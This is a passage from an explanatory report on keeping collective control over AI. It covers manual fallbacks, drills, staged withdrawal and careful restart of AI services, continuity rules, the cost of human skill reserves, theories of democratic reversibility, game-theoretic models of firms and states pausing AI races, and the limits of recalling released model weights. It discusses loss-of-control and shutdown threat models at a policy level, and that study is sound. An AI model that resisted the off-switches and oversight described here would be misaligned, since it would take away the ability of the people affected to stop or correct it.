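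This works well when only one supplier fails, or when a government stops only one company's models, as in June 2026. It works less well when several fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI fixed its first fault after about 34 minutes, but some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so an outage at one site affected other organisations too. No public information has confirmed a common cause for the three companies' outages. Outages at any one of them are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once.

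A customer that had paid for two of these services could still have lost both for part of that morning. Before relying on a second supplier, a buyer should ask whether it shares data centres or cloud companies with the first. Switching to another model would not help if the hospital's objection applies to every model on the market.

### Manual procedures and drills

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen without them. A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over in acceptable time, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a slower manual process or a set of fixed rules, and "irreducible" if it has no viable fallback. A bank can do without an AI assistant that answers customers as long as its contact centre has enough staff. If the bank then cuts the contact centre to save money, the use becomes irreducible even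 though the written plan hasn't changed. Shelby also describes a bank that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then dismantles the rules, when it could have kept them up to date as a fallback.

A drill can show that a fallback would not work in practice, but many banks have rarely or never run one. KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives say they could withstand a large AI disruption, yet around half have tested such a scenario only once and more than a quarter have never tested it. KPMG sells advice to banks and so has an interest in finding them unprepared, but executives who have never run a test have little basis for their confidence.

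The drill also has to last long enough. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days. Some put tasks off until the study was over and others accepted lower standards. Participants often underestimated how long work would take. Ten volunteers can't represent a workforce, but the study shows how a short drill could mislead. A hospital might get through four days without AI by postponing the difficult scans until the AI is back. It should count the unread scans at the end of the drill and have somebody recheck a sample of those that were read.

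*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) adds that fallback procedures have to work when time is short and the person best able to help is busy. It suggests trials that introduce controlled AI errors and record whether people notice them, whether help arrives, and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance. For the hospital, that means holding some drills on the night shift without warning.

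### Leaving slowly and coming back carefully

If the AI is still safe enough to use for a while, the hospital network can avoid the backlog by withdrawing it in stages. Staff start with 600 scans a day and take over another 10 a day each week, until they handle all of them after 40 weeks. The Pentagon's six-month deadline for removing Claude was a staged withdrawal of this general kind. Shorter notice still reduces the backlog. If the network has 20 weeks to retrain staff before the switch-off, it starts with a capacity of 800 scans a day, and the backlog peaks at 14,700 scans instead of 57,400.

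A fault that endangers patients today leaves no time for this. The managers might stop the AI only for the scans it gets wrong, or have a person check each of its findings, which would slow the service but keep it running. For AI agents that act on their own, Perez suggests a delay between an instruction and any irreversible effect, such as holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. These measures limit the damage if a stop comes late. Because the delays also slow the work, Perez would use them only for actions whose potential harm justifies them.

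Han and Boyle argue that stopping a system requires less evidence than restarting it. In the delivery example, reopening a region requires new authorisations, and the gate rejects any issued before the closure. The hospital network could test its repaired software on scans that staff read while it was off, because the software has never processed them. It could then restart with routine scans. Perez notes that current laws contain almost nothing about how to restart a system.

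The backlog will tempt managers to skip these tests. Ten weeks after the switch-off, nearly 25,000 scans are waiting, and turning the AI back on is the quickest way to clear them. Reserve staff reduce this pressure. Han and Boyle also propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, and requiring independent approval for the restart. In the hospital network, someone other than the manager responsible for waiting times would then declare the software safe.

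### What continuity rules require

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for keeping services running. In the United Kingdom, banks must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. Shelby argues that both regimes already apply to AI, but that limits on time offline suit it poorly. A model that assesses loan applications can answer every request on time and still get steadily worse as the bank attracts a new kind of customer. Shelby would therefore set limits on errors as well.

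Few rules require a service to be able to work without AI. Perez examined American continuity rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks. They cover emergency operation and recovery, but none includes this requirement. A hospital could probably comply by having a plan to get the same software running again.

Nuclear power and aviation have stricter rules on how much people must practise. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest these rules as a model for checking work without AI. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an operating test each year. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A hospital could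 similarly set each radiologist a quarterly minimum of unaided scans and an annual test. It would also have to keep records of this practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged pilots to fly by hand, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

### Is a reserve worth its cost?

Reserve staff cost money every year, for an event that may never happen. Their skill also decays if they don't use it. Suppose the hospital network keeps enough people to read 800 scans a day but gives them no practice, and they lose a tenth of their remaining capacity each year. After three years they can read 583 a day. To have a capacity of 800 then, the network would have to start with 1,097, which is more than its entire demand. The network therefore has to keep replenishing skill rather than stockpile it.

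In Gan and Gan's simulation, better AI gives organisations less reason to keep human skill in reserve. Each organisation uses an automated checker to find errors, decides how much human skill to maintain, and bears the full loss from every error it misses. The one with the weakest checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The one with the best checker finds 99.3% and then only 21.5%, because it has stopped giving its staff routine practice. It stopped because extra human skill prevents few errors while the checker works so well. Averaged over periods when the checker is working and when it isn't, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0% for the one with the weakest.

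A manager who cares only about the average is therefore right to let the reserve shrink, but an essential service also has to work on its worst days. Gan and Gan calculate that keeping enough skill to find at least half of all errors during any interruption would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. Its total would still be about a third lower than that of an organisation with a middling checker. The simulation behind these numbers uses invented settings, so a real hospital's costs could be very different. But the results illustrate why an organisation that saves a lot by using AI can often afford to spend part of the saving on staying able to work without it.

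Retraining staff after the AI fails is a poor substitute for having skilled staff already. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and staff lose 10% of their skill each period. An organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout the interruption must therefore start it with 1.372. The requirement is lower if staff keep their skill by doing the work during the interruption, as radiologists would.

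Practice can also be useful while the AI is running. If radiologists read some scans before seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can compare their readings with the AI's and notice when the software gets worse. It is still unclear how much practice is enough.

Some services need few or no reserve staff because they can delay decisions, suspend work, bring in outside experts or accept more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%, although a hospital that did this would call back many healthy patients. A chatbot that tells doctors who is on duty needs little more than a printed rota as a backup, but stroke scans at night need trained staff in reserve because patients can't wait for others to retrain. Neighbouring hospitals could share these staff to reduce the cost, but the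 shared team would be too small if all the hospitals had to stop using the same software in the same week.

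## Which kinds of reversal does collective control need?

Reserve staff can allow one hospital to give up its AI. A whole society's control over AI is harder to define, because people disagree about how much a society must be able to undo to count as in control. Some think people must be able to return to the state they were in before the change. Others think it is enough to be able to stop and choose something else. A third group points out that people sometimes exercise control by making an irreversible choice.

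### Going back, changing course, or choosing for good

The argument for reversibility starts from elections. *Reversibility and Democracy* (2025), a chapter in a book on how democracies treat the future, argues that a system would hardly count as a democracy if its elections could not remove officials and change important policies. There is always another election, so "no-one has the final say in the long run", a phrase the chapter quotes from the political theorist Whelan. The losers also have a reason to accept defeat, since they may win next time and undo what the winners did.

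But changing a law does not always undo its effects. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, calls the ability to change a decision revisability and the ability to undo its effects reversibility, and notes that neither guarantees the other. The invented city that voted to end its AI system for housing benefit had changed its decision but still had no benefits department. In Germany, by contrast, voters went back to paper although the law that permits voting computers still stands. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae argues that this means little unless people can reverse the consequences of a decision as well as the decision itself. Otherwise the losers of the first vote could win the second without gaining anything. For Andrae, reaching a state as useful as the original counts as a return.

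Behr, in *Reversibility in a nutshell*, proposes a similar rule for governments. When they can't predict or contain the consequences of a policy, they should adopt it only if those consequences are reversible, or if they can discontinue it once irreversible harm begins. The example in Behr's *Reversibility* (2019) is a federal court in Hawaii that blocked President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries in March 2017, partly because the ban would do irreparable harm. This is a better example of stopping a policy in time than of reversing one, because the order only suspended the ban while the case continued, and the Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018.

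The second view requires only stopping in time. *Representing future generations* (Thompson, 2010) supports this view by arguing that people today should act as trustees of the democratic process. On the less demanding version of this principle, they should leave future citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have, but they don't have to keep every option open. Thompson's reason is that nobody knows whether people in a hundred years will want national parks, but they will surely need some way of deciding together what they want. For AI, this means that a society may let an old practice die out as long as later citizens can still reject what replaced it.

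Supporters of the third view can point to smallpox, which killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization voted unanimously to try to eradicate it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). Hardly anyone regards this as a loss of control, although eradication was meant to be permanent. Much of the benefit came from that permanence, because every country would have had to keep vaccinating if people had expected the disease to return.

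Permanence in a constitution can also protect later choices. Germany's constitution, for example, bars amendments to some of its basic principles. But politicians may want permanence for worse reasons, and Andrae mentions their wish to leave a legacy.

### When the AI stops and the old practice cannot return

Suppose the city ends its AI system for housing benefit after twenty years instead of six. The old caseworkers have all retired. The old rules relied on a register of local rents that no longer exists, so the city can't go back to them or to anything that claimants would accept as equivalent. The council decides to pay every tenant below a certain income a flat allowance, which a dozen clerks can administer.

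Contrary to the first view, the city seems to have kept control, because the council stopped a system it disliked and replaced it with one it chose. Tenants in expensive streets now get less than an individual assessment would have given them, and no vote can bring the assessments back. But this is the loss of one service, and the city can still govern itself.

The second view fits the case better, though it can be too generous. If the only alternative had been to pay nobody, the council would still have been free to stop the AI and choose another course, but it would hardly have dared to. Stopping gives people control only if at least one alternative is tolerable, so the definition needs a service floor. Even with that floor, each change could leave slightly worse alternatives than the one before. Thompson's principle does not prevent this, because it protects people's ability to decide,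 not the quality of their options.

On the third view, the answer depends on how the practice disappeared. If residents had voted twenty years earlier to let casework die out, knowing that it could not come back, they would have exercised control then. More likely, managers stopped replacing people who retired, and nobody decided to end casework. The smallpox vote was different because governments agreed in advance on the permanent result. They could also have abandoned the campaign in any year before it succeeded, and its success left later generations freer. A company that publishes a model's weights also makes a permanent choice for everyone, but without asking them.

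The second view, with a floor added, therefore seems the best general account of control. It allows permanent choices if the people affected had a say and their successors can still govern themselves. Behr comes close to this position when asked how to recognise an irreversible policy in advance, answering in effect that a policy is irreversible if it destroys the conditions under which people can see it differently and reject it. Eradicating smallpox does not destroy those conditions, although it would break a rule that every consequence must be reversible. The ability to go back is still essential for anything that has no acceptable substitute.

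### Why private off-switches do not add up to a collective one

Users, hospitals and AI companies can each stop by themselves, but whoever stops may then have to compete with those who carry on.

Anthropic gave up a private off-switch of this kind. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped the pledge partly because, according to one executive, unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". A company has an obvious interest in escaping a restrictive promise,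 so this may be an excuse, but it can also be true, as a hypothetical market shows.

Suppose ten firms sell an AI service that harms their customers and brings each firm lawsuits. If all ten continue, their profits don't change. A firm that stops alone loses 30, because its customers go to its rivals. If all ten stop, each gains 15 because the lawsuits end. The outcome depends on how much a firm gains by continuing while the other nine stop. Suppose that gain is 25 in one market and 5 in another.

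| What the firm does | The other nine stop | The other nine continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | +15 | −30 |
| Continues, in the first market | +25 | 0 |
| Continues, in the second market | +5 | 0 |

In the first market, a firm does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If they stop, it gets 25 instead of 15, and if they continue, it gets 0 instead of −30. All ten firms therefore continue and get 0, although each would have got 15 if all had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop doesn't solve it because every firm gains by breaking the promise.

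Enforcement can give firms a reason to stop. If the others stop, a fine of 12 for continuing reduces a firm's gain from cheating to 13, which is less than the 15 from stopping. But a firm that expects the others to cheat will still continue, since paying 12 is better than losing 30 by stopping alone. Only a fine above 30 makes stopping the better choice whatever the others do. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to be above 60.

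In the second market, a firm that expects the others to stop prefers to stop too, because 15 is more than 5. If it expects them to continue, it continues. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. No fine is needed if each firm is confident enough that the others will stop.

Each firm may need a lot of confidence that the others will stop. Let p be the probability that the other nine all do. Suppose that even one rival that continues would take enough customers from a firm that stops to cause it the full loss of 30, while a firm that continues alongside that rival gets 0. Stopping is then worth 15p − 30(1 − p) and continuing is worth 5p, so stopping is better if p is above 75%. If each of the nine is 95% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is only 63%. To raise that chance to 75%, each would have to be about 97% likely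 to stop. Inspections could give firms that confidence without punishing anyone, by letting each firm see what the others are doing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be a trust dilemma. The race could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state should prefer that neither builds it. In the paper's illustrative game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% sure its rival will also hold back. The paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect. That follows from its numbers, but nobody has measured the real payoffs, and the same reasoning requires 75% confidence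 in the invented market.

The same two states can also move from one game to the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as depending on how much harm the states think an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, how large the winner's advantage is, how close the rivals are, and how uncertain the technology is. If the states fear each other's lead more than a catastrophe, both race. If they fear the catastrophe more, trust may be enough for both to stop, and if they fear it more still, each would stop even if the other didn't. Sometimes the leader stops while the laggard races to catch up, so an agreement that reassures only the leader would fail.

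Fear of disaster can be enough to make companies slow down without any government, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself, much as in the second market. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds.

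That result supports inspections inside AI companies, but it offers the public limited reassurance, because the firms in the model care only about their own profits and may race at a level of risk that everyone else would reject. Similarly, the table for the invented market includes customers' losses only through lawsuits. If the firms all did better by continuing, even complete trust between them would not protect the customers, who would need a law.

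Fudenberg and Koh write that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of other leading American AI companies voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. This worry is reasonable, since firms that agree to hold back can also agree to keep newcomers out. An agreement to stop needs supervisors who don't profit from it, and it should state the conditions under which it can end.

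### What is it worth to be able to undo a change?

Suppose that a change has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm of 100. If it is permanent, its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If people can undo it at a cost of 10 before the harm occurs, its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

Being able to undo the change is therefore worth 36. That is the most a society should pay in advance for reserve staff, spare equipment or anything else that keeps this option open.

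The calculation assumes that people find out in time which outcome they face, that undoing the change always works and returns them to zero, and that they never undo a good change by mistake. It also assumes that whoever can undo the change wants to. If a software company gets the benefit and its customers suffer the harm, the company may choose not to undo the change. Adding up gains and losses also treats them as interchangeable, which is inconsistent with Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility for distinctive losses such as the extinction of a species.

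If people have only a 50% chance of noticing the harm in time, and otherwise suffer all of it, the expected value falls from 56 to 38 and the option to reverse loses half its value. This favours changes whose harm appears early and where somebody is looking. Gradual loss of skill or political influence is a bad case, since people may discover it only after reversing it has stopped being easy.

Reversibility can also justify trying something risky. Suppose a change has a 40% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 60% chance of an equally large harm. If the change is permanent, its expected value is −20 and people should refuse it. If they can limit the loss to 10 by reversing it, the expected value is 34. People who want to adopt AI quickly therefore have a reason to pay for ways to reverse it.

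But keeping a way out can reduce the benefit. In the original example, if doing so cuts the benefit from 100 to below 40, the permanent change is the better bet. Smallpox was probably such a case, because a world that kept preparing for the disease to return would have had to keep vaccinating everyone. It is harder to think of uses of AI whose benefits depend so heavily on having no way out. A supplier might offer a lower price for a longer contract, but that is usually a much smaller gain.

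### Which of the four kinds are necessary?

Collective control most needs one part of institutional reversal, because every other collective reversal depends on it. Someone must be able to order a shutdown, pay for an alternative and decide what comes next, and the public must be able to replace that person. If citizens lose their leverage over officials, a working off-switch serves only the people who still control it. Thompson warns that damage to political institutions is harder to repair than people often assume, because these institutions rely on informal habits and on citizens' confidence, which may never return.

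Much of the work can stay with AI. A city can let software calculate benefits indefinitely and still be in control, as long as its council can change the rules and have the change take effect. Some people think fairness always requires a human to make certain decisions, such as setting prison sentences. They will want humans to take back more functions, even if the city can stop the software at any time.

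Thompson also considers who should defend the capacity of people who can't vote yet. Giving them seats in parliament would not work well, because nobody could hold their representatives to account. Thompson prefers an independent commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens, with some of the powers of ancient Rome's tribunes, who could force the legislature to consider their proposals. Such a body could review plans to close a department or training course before they take effect. Thompson expects it would more likely have too little power than too much.

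Physical reversal is necessary wherever an AI system can go on doing serious harm while people argue about it. People don't need to be able to stop every copy if the system acts through a payment network, a laboratory or a fleet of vehicles. They can block it there, as with the dispatch gate in Han and Boyle's delivery example, provided it can't do the same harm by another route. For a hosted model used by millions, a switch at the provider is simpler and safer than thousands of gates, and it is hard to find a substitute for it.

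Collective control needs economic reversal only in the sense that some tolerable alternative must be affordable, though not necessarily to the organisation that made the change. Andrae calls a cost prohibitive only if it deters a whole society from an alternative it would otherwise prefer. By that standard, even the demolition of East Germany's former parliament building in Berlin, which cost more than €100 million, was affordable. A hospital that can't afford to rehire its night-shift readers may be stuck even though the country that funds it is not. When leaving is expensive, public money, a shared reserve or a simpler service can still make an alternative possible, but none of these helps much if every hospital needs to leave at the same time.

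Recovering lost skills matters when work can't wait and has no other fallback, such as reading stroke scans at night, and when people need those skills to judge the AI itself. A council that can't tell good advice from bad has little use for its power to reject it. Society can let other skills go, as most people have with celestial navigation, though those who value a skill for its own sake will disagree.

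### Can control survive without recall?

A society can have collective control without being able to withdraw knowledge, as societies with printing presses have shown. Laws mostly govern what people do with knowledge. Many people know how to pick a lock, so societies rely on better locks, police and insurance. Similarly, owners of weak RSA keys can replace them.

Smallpox is a harder test, because a single release of the virus could undo the eradication. Governments kept safeguards in place after the disease was gone. According to WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016), these included supervising the remaining stocks of the virus, confining work on it to high-containment laboratories, and keeping an international register of rumoured cases for investigators to follow up. Four countries declared stocks in 1981. In 1996, according to WHO, member states decided to have the last stocks destroyed in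 June 1999. But Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (2005) reports that in 2005 they chose to keep the two that remained, in Russia and the United States.

Destroying those stocks would not have ruled out the virus's return. Its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered. Tanne notes that many people now lack immunity because vaccination stopped. In eradicating the disease, the world gave up widespread immunity as a fallback, and it now depends more heavily on laboratories, surveillance and stored vaccine.

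So control has lasted without recall for more than forty years, but under favourable conditions. Governments knew of only a few stocks, handling the virus took rare skills and equipment, and doctors would have noticed an outbreak. Released weights are not confined to a few known copies, and many of their uses take no rare skills or equipment and would be harder to notice. Society can still control their effects if misuse needs something scarce, such as synthetic DNA, or if defenders can repair the damage faster than attackers cause it. Neither safeguard would be enough if a single person with an ordinary computer could use a model to do irreparable harm on a large scale.

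Permanent safeguards also have political drawbacks. Screening DNA orders affects a limited number of companies and laboratories, but searching every home computer for forbidden model weights would require surveillance that many people would consider worse than the risk. It would also give the government a power over its citizens that they might find hard to take back.

People who favour open release add that recall could threaten collective control. A government or company that could delete a model everywhere could also take it away from its own critics. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 can't take a model away from people who hold its weights. This is a good argument for publishing models whose misuse society can contain. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the victims would include people who had no say in its release.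 People can decide together about such a model only before publication, and the company that trained it usually makes that decision alone.
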